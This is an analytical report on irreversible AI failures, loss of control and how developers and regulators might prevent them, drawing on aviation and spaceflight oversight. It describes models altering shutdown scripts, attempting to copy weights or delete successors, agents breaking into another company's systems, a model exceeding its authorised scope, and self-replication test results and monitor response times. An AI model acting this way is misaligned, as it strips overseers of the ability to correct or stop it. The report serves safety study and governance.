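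Suppose a city uses an AI system to check housing benefit claims. In the first year it could switch the system off and bring back the clerks. Ten years later the clerks have retired and nobody has trained replacements. The tax office, the hospitals and the courts now run AI systems that exchange data with the benefits system in a format no person reads. The city could still reverse any one of these changes with some difficulty, but to regain control it would have to reverse most of them at the same time, while people still needed housing, treatment and trials.

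This kind of failure is hard to fit into the damage sum, because repair time starts at the first harm and there may be no identifiable first harm. Each new system may even do better than the clerks it replaces. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than suddenly, and propose that governments watch for early signs of it, as intelligence agencies do with military threats.

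Gruetzemacher calls the gradual route "slow capture" and classes it as accidental, the category for which he recommends circuit-breakers. Circuit-breakers seem poorly suited to slow capture because they trip when something changes too fast, and slow capture might take years without ever crossing a threshold. A city could instead hold a yearly drill in which it runs essential services without AI, and keep enough trained staff to do so. This would cost money even in years when nothing went wrong, so a city under financial pressure would be tempted to stop.

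The outcome is far from certain. People have delegated work to machines and institutions for centuries and have often kept the power to change them. AI systems that served their users well could also warn citizens about a loss of influence and help them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but do not estimate how fast it would operate. They do show that aligning each AI system with its owner may not be enough, because the owners could still compete in ways that leave most people with no say.

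### Tests of self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control would be much harder to shut down. RepliBench, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in April 2025, tests the separate steps this would require: getting hold of the system's weights, renting or breaking into computers, earning money, and keeping the new copy running. In 15 of the 20 task families, the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The models could rent computers and copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that lasted.

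In December 2025 the institute reported that the success rate in its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It still considered self-replication unlikely to succeed in the real world, because the tests used simplified conditions and the models did worse on some of the necessary steps.

An AI system must succeed at every step to escape, so a high average score on the separate steps can overstate its chance of escaping. With a 60% chance at each of four steps, it succeeds at all four only 13% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 66% of the time, so a moderate improvement in test scores could make escape five times as likely. An agent can also retry a failed step, although each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice.

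A model's ability to escape doesn't show that it would try. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list observed cases in which models tried to copy their weights to another server or delete a successor. The best-known cases come from 2024 experiments by Apollo Research, which gave models a goal, let them discover a plan to replace them, and provided files that looked like weights. The models took such actions in only a small share of runs, and the weights were not real.

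### Tests of shutdown resistance

Researchers have disputed more sharply whether models interfere with their own shutdown. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple mathematics problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. The models had access to the shutdown script, and some altered it so that they could finish the problems.

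OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, the number fell to 7. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or accepting shutdown mattered more. When they told the models explicitly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

Palisade then ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, with many versions of the instructions. Several models still interfered, one of them in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to, while others almost never interfered. The models were more likely to disobey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their most important rules.

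These results are poor evidence that models want to survive. A model trained to complete tasks may treat a shutdown script as one more obstacle, like a missing file. But an engineer trying to stop a system has the same problem whatever the reason for the interference. A confused model is easier to correct, because the developer can find clearer wording and train the model to follow it. The experiments also gave models access to their own off switch, which a careful developer would avoid, so they don't show that a model could disable a switch on a separate computer.

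Two events from January 2026 complicate this picture. Gruetzemacher cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an example of unplanned coordination, although people had set up the agents and could tell them what to post. The developer's control failed when the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into someone else's machine that month, but the model had not resisted shutdown and had tried to quit.

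### What the incidents of 2026 show

None of the known incidents of 2026 was a loss of control in Gruetzemacher's sense, because the developers regained control without extreme cost. On Apollo's scale, even the July attack on Hugging Face was probably a deviation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues would take it more seriously. Level 4 on their warning scale of 0 to 5 includes cases with three or more simultaneous warning signs, strategic concealment by the system and measurable harm. The July attack arguably had all of these features, but it happened in a test, and level 4 also refers to widespread incidents in systems that customers use.

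For Christiano's side, the attack is a failure developers can learn from. The agents acted when they had no realistic chance of escaping correction, and they left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read. If future systems also misbehave long before they can escape correction, developers will have many more chances to learn.

Yudkowsky's side can reply that these agents were reckless, and that nobody would have noticed a patient one. We can't tell from the incidents how many patient systems exist. They weaken the idea that every misaligned AI will wait, but the argument from the first critical try requires only one that does.

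The attack also illustrates, on a small scale, Gruetzemacher's warning about ending containment before neutralising the threat. OpenAI restarted its test after a partial repair, and keys left behind by the first agents later let other agents back in. But OpenAI still had people, computers and a working internet to try again with.

Even a visible failure helps only if the developer acts on it. Christiano thinks alignment is much harder for institutions than for scientists because a company can build a profitable product without solving the problem, so nothing forces it to learn. OpenAI had harmless warnings weeks before the July attack but made the larger changes only after its agents had broken into another company.

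## What irreversible failures require before release, and who should decide

The attack on Hugging Face did not prevent OpenAI from tightening its controls after July. When a failure might be irreversible, a developer has to learn what it can before release. But testing delays the system's benefits, so the developer has to judge how much delay the extra knowledge is worth.

### The value of waiting

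In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a similar choice, whether to develop a stretch of wilderness. An owner who preserves the land this year can still build on it next year, but an owner who builds can't get the wilderness back. Arrow and Fisher showed that if better information about the costs and benefits will arrive in the meantime, keeping the option to build later is worth something even to an owner who doesn't mind taking risks.

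Suppose an AI release has a 90% chance of gaining 10 units for everyone it affects and a 10% chance of losing 50. The expected value of releasing now is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

Suppose also that waiting three months costs 2 units of the gain but reveals a bad release in time to cancel it. The expected value of waiting is

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2

Releasing now is worthwhile, but waiting is better. If a quick rollback would limit the loss to 5, though, releasing now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, and the developer shouldn't wait. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the possible loss is more than 18.

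The example assumes a perfect test. If three months of testing catches only a fraction q of bad releases, waiting is worth 7.2 − 5(1 − q), which is better than releasing now only if q is above 36%. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could push q close to zero, and the developer would learn almost nothing from the delay. Tests also need to be better when the stakes are higher. If the possible loss is 1,000, releasing now has an expected value of −91, and even after waiting, the developer should release only if its tests catch at least 93% of bad releases.

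The best choice for the developer may not be the best choice for everyone. Suppose the developer receives the whole gain but bears only a fifth of the loss of 50. Releasing now is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the developer and waiting is worth 7.2, so it releases, even though waiting would be better overall. Competition can also lead a developer to release early. If a rival took enough customers during the delay to reduce the developer's gain by 6 instead of 2, waiting would be worth only 3.6. Even a developer that bore the whole loss would then release now, because that is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

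### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected to demanding proof of safety in advance. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that people become safer mostly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. A rule against any trial without a guarantee of safety prevents some errors, but it also prevents people from learning from the trial and allows harm that the new product would have prevented. Wildavsky favoured anticipation, which means preventing a danger before it occurs, when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. Otherwise he preferred resilience, the ability to recover.

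*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) makes a similar case. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model designed to work on one problem for a very long time, and the model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's training and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. When OpenAI reran a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

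This is reasonable evidence for limited trials, although OpenAI judged its own results and reran only situations it already knew about. But one failure spread beyond the trial. OpenAI had told the model to report some results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the model also posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already used the method it described in their own work. This caused no harm because the method was just a more efficient way to train a small language model. If the model had posted instructions for a weapon, a small trial would have been enough to cause irreversible harm.

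Developers can learn from a small trial about faults that are common enough to occur in it, visible, and mild enough to recover from. They learn little about a fault that occurs once in a billion tasks or only when a thousand agents work together. They also can't learn what a model would do once it was able to take over, which is the problem behind the argument from the first critical try. Wildavsky's advice helps little here, because a takeover would be hard to predict and might leave nobody able to recover.

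### Irreversibility in developers' own rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes irreversibility in its five criteria for deciding which abilities to track most closely. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of advanced AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or have no feasible way to remedy it. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

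OpenAI tracks three categories and sets two thresholds for each:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes a biological weapon without human help |
| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or attacks in new ways given only a goal |
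| Self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. At the Critical threshold, it also requires them during development, since people could steal the model or lose control of it before release. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards strong enough for a Critical model.

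OpenAI applied this framework to Astra on 1 September 2026, when it rated the model Critical for hacking. It began releasing the model with restrictions two days later. OpenAI decides what counts as an adequate safeguard, so outsiders can't easily check whether it followed its own rule. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Vetting customers makes misuse less likely, but it doesn't stop the model from taking harmful actions of its own.

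The rules are weakest for failures that could disable the means of correction. OpenAI studies self-replication and resistance to shutdown as research categories, without fixed thresholds, because it thinks it doesn't yet understand the risks well enough. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, sets three tiers for loss of control. At the highest tier, monitoring can't reliably detect whether the model is evading human control. But OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. It still bases decisions about the most serious risks on its older Preparedness Framework. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising that older framework.

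OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and recommends what to do. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees its decision. Leadership may also relax the safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI may do this only if it concludes that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly and stays more cautious than the other developer.

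Anthropic's policy also depends on what competitors do. The company used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies more on published risk reports and safety plans. The change is understandable, because if one careful company stops, the others can continue. But a second dangerous release still adds to the risk, even if a competitor has been reckless. If two releases each have an independent 10% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19%.

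### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI's behaviour after the attack is better evidence than its written rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites the attack and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level as reasons for caution. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

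On 20 September, a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its systems and fixed the flaws they found, The Straits Times reports. Training resumed on 1 October. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research have also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

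OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In the terms of the earlier example, OpenAI waited, found a bad release and cancelled it. Customers lost the model's potential benefits, but nobody had to repair the harm it might have caused.

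OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. Once someone orders a stop, a central "control room" can end the model's output within 35 seconds, so each research project doesn't have to build its own off switch.

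If staff use all the time allowed, an agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first raises a concern. Stopping an agent after an hour would probably have limited the July attack, which lasted for days, but would have been much too late to save PocketOS's database. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and public release. During research, models run in isolated environments without live internet access. Staff can later give them access to the company's code and messages, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring at that stage. OpenAI expects these safeguards to slow its releases.

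### Safety cases

OpenAI also wants developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the long-term aim as a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For an agent in training, the developer might claim that the agent can't reach the internet, support this by describing the barriers and the results of attempts to break them, and list the remaining doubts.

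With a safety case, the developer has to argue that continuing is safe, so staff don't first have to prove that it is dangerous. OpenAI admits that it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings complications that are hard to predict. It would also be difficult to make a safety case for a model that hides its intentions.

Safety cases can fail even for a familiar machine. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that a proper safety case would have identified the danger. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the document as a formality. An independent adviser signed it off without checking it properly.

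### Independent checks in aviation and spaceflight

Some industries kept independent checks because they couldn't count on a second attempt. NASA opened a centre for independent verification and validation of software in 1993, as recommended after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Its engineers examine the software for important missions using methods they choose themselves. They have a different budget and different managers from the people who write the software, so the managers of a late mission can't save money by cutting the checks.

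After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators found that NASA's safety staff still depended too much on the programme they were supposed to check. They recommended a separate engineering authority to decide whether the shuttle programme could depart from its technical requirements. It would be funded directly by NASA's headquarters and have no responsibility for costs or schedules. The authority would be able to refuse permission to depart from a requirement, whereas NASA's software centre could only find and report faults.

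DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires more independent checking where a failure would do more harm. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure. At level A, where a failure could cause a crash, developers must meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the author must check the work for 30 of them. At level D, where the effect would be minor, only two of 26 objectives need independent checks. The checker can work for the same company, so this independence is weaker than NASA's.

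Aviation engineers also can't rely on trials alone. Regulators expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 800 years to fly that long. Engineers therefore study how parts can fail, add backups and trace each requirement to the code that meets it. AI developers have no comparable way to check what a model's weights will do, so they can't copy this part of aviation's approach.

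### The Boeing 737 MAX

A check can remain in place without being independent. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify each new type of airliner, but it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing employees helped check the 737 MAX under this arrangement.

The aircraft had a new program, MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds, and rated its effects as less than catastrophic. But in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but it found no evidence that they had told the agency.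 In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they felt potentially undue pressure.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS, an automated flight-control system, on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed and killed 189 people. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and allowed other 737 MAX aircraft to keep flying while Boeing prepared a software patch. The agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed 132 days after the Lion Air flight, before the patch was ready, and killed another 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the model, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States.

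Boeing and the FAA could fix the aircraft, but they could not undo the harm from a crash. After the first crash, they treated the problem as a defect they could patch while the aircraft stayed in service, even though each further failure could kill everyone on board.

Having government staff do all the checking isn't a simple solution. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also understood MCAS better than the FAA's did. But they worked for the company that wanted to sell the aircraft, and the FAA, which had the authority, lacked important facts.

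### Embedded knowledge and independent authority

AI developers face the same difficulty. People who work alongside a training team see problems early, when changes are easier to make. They know which results surprised the team and which tests it left out. A separate group that sees only the finished model may discover problems too late.

Early involvement matters even more for AI, because a model can do harm before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who tested only the final version could not have caught the failure behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also says that risks now emerge during development.

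But embedded staff answer to managers who want to finish the project. They may start to share the team's assumptions, or decide that objecting will hurt them more than staying silent. An error budget restrains a software team only after failures have happened, so where a single failure could be irreversible, someone has to be able to stop the team beforehand.

An independent safety group has different weaknesses. It may lack information, insist on tests that have little to do with the real danger, or block useful releases because it would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a benefit. Product teams may then hide problems from it. It could also give developers a reason to care less about testing, as Microsoft's separate testers did.

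OpenAI's own failures suggest that information is of limited use to people without the authority to act on it. People close to the work noticed warning signs before both the GPT-4o update and the July attack, but they could not, or did not, stop either one.

A company can embed most of its safety staff in product teams and give a small separate group control over a few decisions. Product teams could change a filter or a system prompt on their own, because they can reverse the change within hours. They would need the separate group's consent to publish weights, give agents access to other organisations' systems or start a training run that might produce a Critical model. To keep that consent from becoming a formality, the group would need its own budget, direct access to records and staff, and managers whose pay didn't depend on the release date.

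OpenAI has some elements of this design. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. Under the 30-minute rule, staff should pause the model unless they can show that nothing is wrong, which protects against a manager who would rather keep the run going. But the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations, and the leaders who can overrule it are also responsible for the company's revenue.

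### Outside assessors inside the company

A developer can also bring in outside evaluators. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar commitment. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

These embedded assessors work inside OpenAI but don't belong to its product teams. Each has a different job, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inside of models during training. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them or their successors. Apollo Research's *A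 Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work, so readers should be able to judge how much a favourable report is worth.

Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before a substantive conversation with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. This matters because, at Boeing, an assessor who had seen only the official documents on MCAS would probably have missed the pilot's ten-second reaction. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

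Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of what the assessors can investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's description of the restrictions agrees with Apollo's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations and OpenAI's voluntary decision to let them in, though he says the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

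Full access also creates risks, because assessors could leak training methods and every extra account gives thieves another way in. A company can reduce these risks with secure rooms and background checks. The risks justify some restrictions, but they aren't a reason to let OpenAI choose which employees an assessor may interview.

Even with full access, the assessors could only warn people. OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release a model. Publication puts some pressure on the leadership, but a report that appears months after an irreversible failure would be too late.

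### Common limits and legal authority

A company that waits alone can lose customers to one that doesn't. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels of ability until they can understand and monitor their models better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed the idea, though Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. In the earlier example, a shared limit would reduce the cost of waiting from 6 units towards 2, because no rival could take the market while the company waited.

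The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more dangerous without appearing to approach the limit. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

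Both leading developers now say that companies should not make these decisions alone. Lehane writes that laboratories largely set their own rules for the most serious risks, and wants Congress to require common tests and independent assessments. According to Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring independently audited risk reports and says that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees but doubts that audits will achieve much unless someone can act on a bad result.

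Lawsuits also work poorly against irreversible harm. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, the victims could recover at most a tenth of it. The company would have had too little reason to be careful, like the developer in the example who paid only a fifth of the loss. If the failure was a permanent loss of control, there might be no court to hear the case.

The American proposal *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would give government a larger role. Federal agencies would define levels of hazard and the safeguards each requires, as they already do for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as the Pentagon's inspectors do in weapons factories. An examiner with legal power to stop a training run would be more independent than any company's safety group. The FAA had that kind of power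 over the 737 MAX, but it didn't know what Boeing's engineers knew. A new agency would need people who can understand a training run as it happens, and many of them now work for the companies they would have to inspect.
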